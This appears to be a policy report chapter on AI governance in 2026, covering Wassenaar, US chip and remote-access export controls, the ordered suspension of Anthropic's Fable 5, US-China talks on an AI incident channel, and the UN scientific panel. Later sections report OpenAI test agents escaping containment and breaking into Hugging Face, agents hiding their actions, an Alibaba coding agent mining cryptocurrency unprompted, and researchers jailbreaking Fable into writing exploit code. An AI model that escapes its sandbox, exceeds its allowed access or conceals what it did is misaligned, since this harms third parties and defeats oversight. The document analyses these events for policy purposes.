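### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Supplier states coordinate many of their export controls through four informal groups. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the group for conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses. It began work in 1996, replacing COCOM, a Cold War committee through which Western countries kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), Wassenaar's 42 members include nearly all developed Western countries, as well as Russia and India.

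Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement maintain a list of munitions and a list of dual-use goods and technologies, including electronics, computers and information security. They also report certain sales and refusals, but the arrangement isn't legally binding, and no member can stop another from granting a licence. China isn't a member. A diplomat in Vienna told The Star that Beijing had never applied, but Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, write that it applied in the 2000s. China has nevertheless copied some entries from the lists into its own controls, including some on drones.

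Wassenaar's members tried to control hacking tools long before AI models could hack. In December 2013, after reports that authoritarian governments were buying Western spyware, they added an entry on "intrusion software" to their control list. It covered the systems that create, deliver or control such software, and the technology for developing it. When the United States published a draft rule to implement it in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need a licence to tell a colleague abroad about a flaw. The United States withdrew the draft and sought changes to the entry, and in 2017 the members agreed to exempt reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule came out in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision. The entry probably still doesn't cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking, because it applies to software specially designed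 or modified for that purpose.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have to agree unanimously on every addition to its control lists, and Russia has been vetoing new items since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The other members can't easily remove Russia. According to an analysis summarised in WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, Russia would not vote for its own expulsion and values its seat partly because it can block proposals that might harm its interests. American support for the arrangement has weakened. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

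SIPRI reports that a growing number of states and the European Union have responded by controlling, on their own, goods that Wassenaar members had proposed and discussed but could not list. In September 2024 the United States did this for quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment, and waived its licence requirement for countries with equivalent controls. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes such national measures as an early step towards a group without Russia. No such group has replaced Wassenaar, and SIPRI notes that members still worked through controls on semiconductors and quantum computers there before adopting them nationally. Wassenaar has therefore kept some value as a place for technical discussion, although governments make the decisions elsewhere.

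### Four years of chip controls

The American controls on AI chips went well beyond any Wassenaar list. In October 2022, the Commerce Department required a licence to sell chips to China if they exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower connections but the same processing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these chips.

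In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped testing how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips and tightened the limits on processing power. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less processing power, but its fast memory let it run trained models well. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump offered China the H200, a much stronger chip, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the department began to consider H200 licences case by case and capped a chip's total sales to China at half its US sales volume.

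Chinese companies could also rent time in foreign data centres on leading Nvidia processors that they could not legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

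The United States first restricted renting directly in November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters anywhere need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

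"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that work as a single network, but a customer could apparently still rent less than the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. Chips rented this way could work for running a frontier model but would be poorly suited to training one.

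The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American-owned customers in those countries are exempt. The same document formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

Each of these rules changed what companies could sell, usually within weeks, which no treaty body in the earlier cases managed to do for AI. But the department based each limit on the products then on sale, and Nvidia's engineers designed around it within months. Several of the later changes to the rules came from policy shifts in Washington. The department restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again by August, although the risk from the chip had not changed.

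### What the controls have achieved

Advanced chips are easier to control than most dual-use goods because very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, three companies supply almost all the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Nearly every advanced chip plant also uses American tools or software. The United States uses this to claim authority over chips that foreign factories make with its technology, even if the chips never enter the country.

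The United States still needs help from other supplier countries. The Star reports that a Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, ordered one of ASML's most advanced machines in 2018, and that the United States reportedly lobbied the Netherlands to refuse the export licence. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, but the Dutch government decided whether to license its export. ASML never delivered it. In 2023, after talks with Washington, the Netherlands and Japan introduced wider restrictions on chip-making equipment, which the 42 Wassenaar members could not have agreed on.

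In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. This suggests that the controls have limited how much China can build in one place, though a comparison of two sites can't measure the gap between the two countries.

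The controls have had less effect on the quality of Chinese models, which are only some months behind the American ones. Smuggling is part of the reason. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That wide range shows how little enforcers know about the smuggling. Chinese developers have also learned to train good models with less computing power, and they could legally rent chips abroad until the November rule.

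Huawei is catching up in volume. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models. The controls probably sped this up by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and it has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

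### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

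The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad.

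The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, a weaker system could have done the same damage, and the incident is poor evidence that new capability creates pressure. But officials were not reacting to the Amazon report alone. Mythos Preview had alarmed them in April, and they had reason to fear what a more serious bypass might release.

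IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats a White House official's remark to Politico that the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block the release for everyone and used export law because it knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the licence requirement, and access returned the next day.

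An executive order of 2 June had already called for a gentler, voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic works as a threat to any company that declines to take part. On 26 June OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and have refused to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether companies may still share them with foreign governments.

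### When an ally loses access

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes politicians in several countries who compared AI to electricity and warned against depending on a supply that a foreign government could switch off. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

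Having a second option is expensive. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. On 3 June, before the cut-off, the European Commission proposed a package that aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, but it had not settled how to finance the estimated €422 billion of investment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Britain and Singapore. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University suggested smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth the cost of a race.

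IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes that the order was a weapon against Europe, since Americans lost access too and the wording about foreigners probably came from the only legal tool available. That is a fair reading of the motive, but hospitals and defence ministries abroad remain at risk because the Commerce Department can withdraw access again without having to notify foreign governments.

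Allies have moved closer to the United States in some respects. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, in the same month as the cut-off. The EU was also preparing a dialogue with Washington that would include frontier models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for trusted partners to be included so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". A unilateral control thus created demand for a shared rule.

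A cut-off also works only while the model stays on its developer's servers. Once a company publishes the weights, it can't take them back (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Other governments that fear Washington will cut off their access therefore have a reason to prefer open models, many of which are Chinese.

### Time, bargaining power and trust

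Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls keep the most dangerous systems in fewer hands while governments work out rules, and give the United States something to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint. China's chip shortage supports the first claim. But the shortage helps diplomacy only if governments use the time to negotiate, and in four years of controls they have not produced a binding limit on frontier AI.

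Governments have had mixed results using export controls to bargain. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, and China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Within weeks, each side suspended its measure for a year. Countries can evidently trade controls for concessions, but this deal mostly removed restrictions the two had just imposed. When Trump offered China the H200 chip, he asked for a share of the revenue rather than any commitment on AI.

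Critics reply that controls destroy the trust an agreement would need. SIPRI argues that China's sudden restrictions on minerals and the American use of controls to win trade concessions both erode trust and make it harder to defend export controls as a tool against the spread of weapons. The two governments have kept talking despite this. Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that Xi called for closer cooperation on AI on 18 November, the day before he met Trump in Shenzhen and the November rule took effect. Rivals with very little trust in each other have also made arms agreements when they could check compliance. The concentration of chip-making, which makes the controls effective, could help inspectors keep track of chips.

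American policy has been too erratic for the bargaining argument to be convincing so far. The Chinese government would need to believe that chips would keep coming if it accepted limits on AI in return for them, and it has seen Washington ban the H20 and allow it again within months. The American offer also becomes less valuable as Huawei produces more chips.

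## The talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a notification channel through which each government would alert the other to a serious AI incident. It is the most concrete result of talks that began in 2024 and then stopped for more than two years. Washington can restrict exports without Beijing's consent, but the channel needs both governments to take part.

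### From Geneva to New York

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping decided to open talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials held a single round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards the White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) attributes the talks' failure partly to the Americans wanting to discuss technical matters while the Chinese wanted a broader conversation. Seth Center, who led the American team, complained that the Chinese approach was "scripted" and did not suit a subject as new and changeable as AI.

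The subject came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). *Deep mutual distrust* reports that Trump and Xi agreed to restart the AI dialogue, but *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they discussed the idea without formalising it.

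American officials had hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's return visit in September. They also wanted a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. Neither happened in time, and AI became one item in trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September.

Bessent proposed the notification channel there, for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that issues "relating to AI" were discussed (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the meeting, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under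 the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). The AI talks had therefore moved from diplomats and security officials in 2024 to the officials who negotiate tariffs.

### Two texts from Washington

Trump and Xi endorsed the channel during Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own list of results, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI match closely except in their vocabulary. The American passage, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the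 term, but the Chinese list uses only "AI".

The difference in wording could matter in practice. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a Chinese official could argue that an accident with an ordinary model is not an "SI incident". The Chinese wording makes that argument harder.

The leaders also described their aims very differently in public. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

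### Three accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent described more fully what the United States wanted from the dialogue. Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

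Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that day that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not discussed what the minimum was. He also said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes one sentence on AI to Xi, who said the countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, and the only agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

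A day later Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, a claim that appears in neither account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the claim from that interview. He spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally said no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would require a human to take part when a drone chooses a radar to attack, while the last would let the drone choose alone as long as a person had ordered the operation.

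So far, the only evidence of the understanding is this interview with a treasury secretary. No written version is known, and the Chinese readout does not mention military decisions. Bessent spoke on 20 November, the last scheduled day of the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons, where the United States was seeking a non-binding text. A spoken understanding with Xi fits that policy well because it creates no legal duty and gives no other country a say in its wording.

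The table sets out what each side has said in public about the main points.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | On risks and benefits of "SI", next exchange "by November 2026" | On risks and benefits of AI, next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Notification channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
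| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | No mention in the September list or the Shenzhen readout |
| Guardrails | Trump reports agreement on an undefined minimum | Xi calls for coordination on safety and human control |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent reports an agreement | No mention in the Shenzhen readout |

Only the first two rows appear in both governments' texts. The two governments have not agreed to limit how AI companies train or release models. The working group that American officials wanted does not appear in either September text. It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange was a separate event. Yonhap understood the exchange to be the Shenzhen summit itself. If that is right, the second session of the dialogue was part of an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran.

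Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The main topic appears to be trade, including tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### What the channel would carry

Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert.

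In July 2026, 700 agents from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face, which is not Chinese. The wording does not settle whether Washington would owe Beijing a warning in such a case. The encryption weaknesses that American companies disclosed in December are harder to classify, because they also affect Chinese users but a discovery in a laboratory may not count as an "incident".

The channel would be most useful when an accident looks like an attack. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and Beijing at first thinks accident and attack equally likely. If Washington would report every accident but also pass off one attack in five as an accident, a warning should raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident from one half to five sixths. If Washington would lie about every attack, Beijing would learn nothing from a warning. Details that Chinese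 engineers could check for themselves, such as the addresses of the servers involved, would make a warning more believable.

A channel can also lead one government to misread the other's silence. If Beijing expects a warning after every accident, it may take the absence of one as a sign of attack, even if the company responsible just hasn't told the American government yet. Lim and Kok describe private-sector involvement as a key element missing from the plan. Companies will usually know about an accident first, and agents can do damage within hours, so how quickly one government can warn the other depends on how quickly companies are required to report.

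### The hotline and the rules at sea

Berkowitz notes that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 was actually a teleprinter link, and it solved the problem of slow messages between the two leaders. During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev had taken about twelve hours to reach John F. Kennedy. Under the 1963 memorandum, each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its own leader, and operators tested the line around the clock.

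The hotline first mattered in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards it. This was useful because Soviet forces could see the aircraft and might have misread their purpose. An AI warning could serve the same purpose, but network traffic is harder to interpret than a flight of aircraft.

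The 1963 memorandum let the leaders decide when to use the hotline. A second agreement, in 1971, required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Diplomats could adapt this rule for the United States and China by requiring a warning when an AI model in one country acts without authorisation against systems in the other. Such a rule would avoid the argument over what counts as superintelligence because it would depend on what happened rather than on how capable the model is.

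The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet warships behaved, without limiting the size or location of either fleet. The ships had been shadowing each other so closely that some collided. Under the agreement, they would keep clear of each other, would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles, and would use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. Officers from the two navies met every year to review the incidents, and they kept doing so when relations deteriorated after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

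That agreement worked because both navies faced the same danger, each captain could see whether the other was following the rules, and commanders could discipline their captains. With AI, much of the dangerous conduct happens inside private companies, where a rival government sees little of it. China and the United States could still copy the agreement's annual review. They would need technical officials who meet regularly regardless of the state of trade talks, which is close to the working group Washington failed to get.

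The two countries have a poor record with direct lines. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999. In August 2022 Beijing suspended regular talks on maritime safety in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has often withheld contact during crises, which is when Moscow and Washington meant their own line to be used. In September 2026 the American and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and China's willingness to finish it would help show whether this has changed.

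### Why they resumed talking

The reasons Bessent gave in May were consistent with recent events in AI. The month before, Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and the proposed protocol concerned the misuse of such models. By September, the Hugging Face break-in had occurred and company executives had again warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the summit agenda to fears of catastrophic risk. In China, an internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its agents had escaped a test environment.

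But rising capability alone cannot explain the timing of the talks. The two governments held no official AI talks in the 859 days between the Geneva round and the New York meeting, while METR's time horizon for leading models, at 131 days per doubling, grew about ninetyfold. Talks resumed after a trade truce in October 2025 had improved relations, and each later step came at or just before a meeting of the two leaders. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) also announced Xi's September visit, well before the summer's incidents.

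The thaw in trade gave officials an occasion to discuss an AI warning system, but AI incidents created the demand for one. Tariff negotiators had no need for such a system. The proposal addresses a specific new problem. People could always break into foreign networks, but they knew they were doing it. More autonomous AI can cause intrusions that nobody ordered, and a warning helps most in those cases.

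Why China agreed is also disputed. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. In *Deep mutual distrust*, an adviser to the Chinese government suggests nearly the opposite. He thinks China may no longer feel the need to make talks conditional on chip supplies, because its own laboratories have released a series of impressive models since April. If Bessent is right, keeping the American lead helps the talks. On the adviser's account, China negotiates more readily as it catches up, and tighter chip controls could lead it to make chip supplies a condition again. Chips were not on the New York agenda, which is consistent with the adviser's account, though Roytburg reports that looser controls were still among Xi's main requests that week.

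The United States and China agreed on a channel a little over four months after the Beijing summit, which is about how long METR's time horizon takes to double. No UN body in the earlier cases acted that fast on AI. But the agreement has not yet absorbed the pressure, because a channel with no known staff or trigger for its use does not change what either government or any company does.

### Distrust and shared danger

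Sceptics can point to what the two sides said about each other in the weeks before the Washington summit. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models by collecting their answers, a method known as distillation, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for slower AI development, but he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips. A Chinese state newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

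Chinese officials suspect that talk of safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead, and Amodei's combination of proposals gave them some reason to. American officials allege that China sends spies to unofficial dialogues between academics and retired officials. They also have trouble finding the right negotiating partner, since several Chinese agencies oversee AI. Before the summit, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai doubted that the governments would get beyond a statement of principles, and thought concrete steps "might also need some accident or crisis". The September agreement went slightly further than he expected, but it still lacks all the difficult details.

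Optimists reply that a warning channel requires very little trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only acknowledge their shared vulnerabilities. China has also had incidents, including an Alibaba coding agent that mined cryptocurrency without instructions. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but also unnecessary at this stage, because the leaders could give officials room to work by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. The Soviet precedents support this view, since Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline and the naval rules while each was preparing to fight the other.

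Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Fortune on 12 September that Trump and Xi should share the Nobel peace prize if they reached a deal on AI. He added, "I don't think this is hard. This is like a one-page document." A deal about warnings could plausibly be that short. The hotline memorandum and the naval agreement were each only a few pages long, and a trigger modelled on the 1971 rule would fit in a paragraph.

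But Altman was talking about the danger of losing control of AI in a race for dominance, and a promise to warn each other would not slow that race. A deal to slow the race would have to define which systems it covered and let each side check the other's laboratories. Although New START limited weapons that satellites can count, the treaty ran to hundreds of pages with its protocol and annexes, largely because the United States and Russia had to agree on what inspectors could see.

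## The United Nations scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and the Security Council

In September 2026, the same week Trump and Xi endorsed their notification channel, most other governments were discussing AI at the United Nations in New York. The UN gives every country a seat, unlike two-country talks, but it has little power over the two states where companies build nearly all frontier models. In August 2025, its General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An accident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 gave the panel its first chance to respond to a specific incident.

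### How the two bodies work

UN members promised to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024. The General Assembly set up both bodies eleven months later without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied, and the Assembly appointed the secretary-general's 40 nominees in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must declare conflicts of interest.

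This time the Assembly did vote, 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the UN should not dictate how AI is governed. The panel has no power to do that, since its yearly reports must be relevant to policy without recommending a particular one. The reports also exclude military AI. The panel reviews existing research and cannot make a company hand over records.

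UN staff support the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but do not direct its scientific work, and its findings need no UN approval, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel and the Global Dialogue both rely largely on existing UN staff and voluntary contributions.

Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and more in choosing its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Oweke also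 criticises the resolution for not specifying how the panel should write its own rules.

The Global Dialogue is for discussion among governments, companies, scientists and campaigners. It meets for two days a year and can't adopt binding rules.

### The first report and the Geneva meeting

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed the panel. The report covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety, and its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that, with growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm.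 Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, also leads the separate International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the AI summits.

The report describes a dilemma for governments. They need evidence to make good rules, but if they wait for clear evidence they may act too late. The dilemma is real, but it doesn't settle what a government should do, because a danger that never materialises also looks uncertain beforehand. It is a good argument for measures that do little harm if the fear proves wrong, such as incident reporting, but a halt to development would need stronger evidence.

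Ambassadors Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Tammsaar said that the concentration of frontier developers in the United States and China left other countries with many questions. Developing countries in particular feared falling too far behind to catch up. López pointed out that some governments still struggle with basic internet connections, and for these countries access to AI is at least as urgent as control of it.

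The Geneva meeting was formally to produce a co-chairs' summary, which is not binding. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly larger task, because its co-chairs are supposed to seek common understandings among governments on priorities for AI governance. Any understandings they reach will only feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

### The breach at Hugging Face

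Developers often test AI agents by giving them tasks on computers meant to be closed off from the outside world. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without OpenAI intending it. Developers use Hugging Face's website to share models and data.

On 21 September the UN panel published a brief on the incident, the first of the short reports it can issue between its annual ones. The brief describes three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to a loss of control: an agent with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Suppose an agent scores points for solving puzzles and has instructions not to look up the answers. If training has taught it to prioritize the score over the instructions, it has a misaligned goal. It can do harm only if it can also hack well enough to reach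 the answers and its test computer is connected to where they are stored. Bengio said that all three conditions had come together in a real system that summer.

The panel drew two lessons from this. The first is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which better-run tests would fix. The second, which worries the panel more, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, stronger barriers may work only until agents learn to plan around them. The panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One breach would be weak evidence for that conclusion, but the brief also draws on wider research into agents with unintended goals, and it does not predict a severe loss of control.

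No person chose the target, so the incident is better evidence of pressure from rising capability than an ordinary cyberattack would be, even though careless security contributed to it.

The panel responded about two months after the breach, which is fast for a UN body. It saved time by publishing an unedited version of its brief, and Oweke notes that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel has no power to inspect OpenAI's systems, so it can't independently establish how the agents behaved.

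### The call led by Finland and Norway

The same day, the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal for international control of AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, describes a declaration by 22 countries. This is the same document, since the date, the leading countries and the demand for human control all match. The published list has 22 names, but they represent only 20 countries and the European Commission, because two are Finnish and one is the Commission's president. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The Call was open to further signatures.

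The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among those who signed. By 22 September the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The group formed quickly and informally. When Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*).

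The Call recommends that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It recommends that governments coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also recommends that UN members build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

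The text was clearly a response to recent incidents, since it refers to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. That description fits the Hugging Face breach. Testing before release, the text's best-known demand, protects the public from a finished product. It would not have prevented the breach, because the agents did their damage during OpenAI's testing. A rule for this danger would have to cover how companies run and contain unreleased models.

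### Two days of speeches

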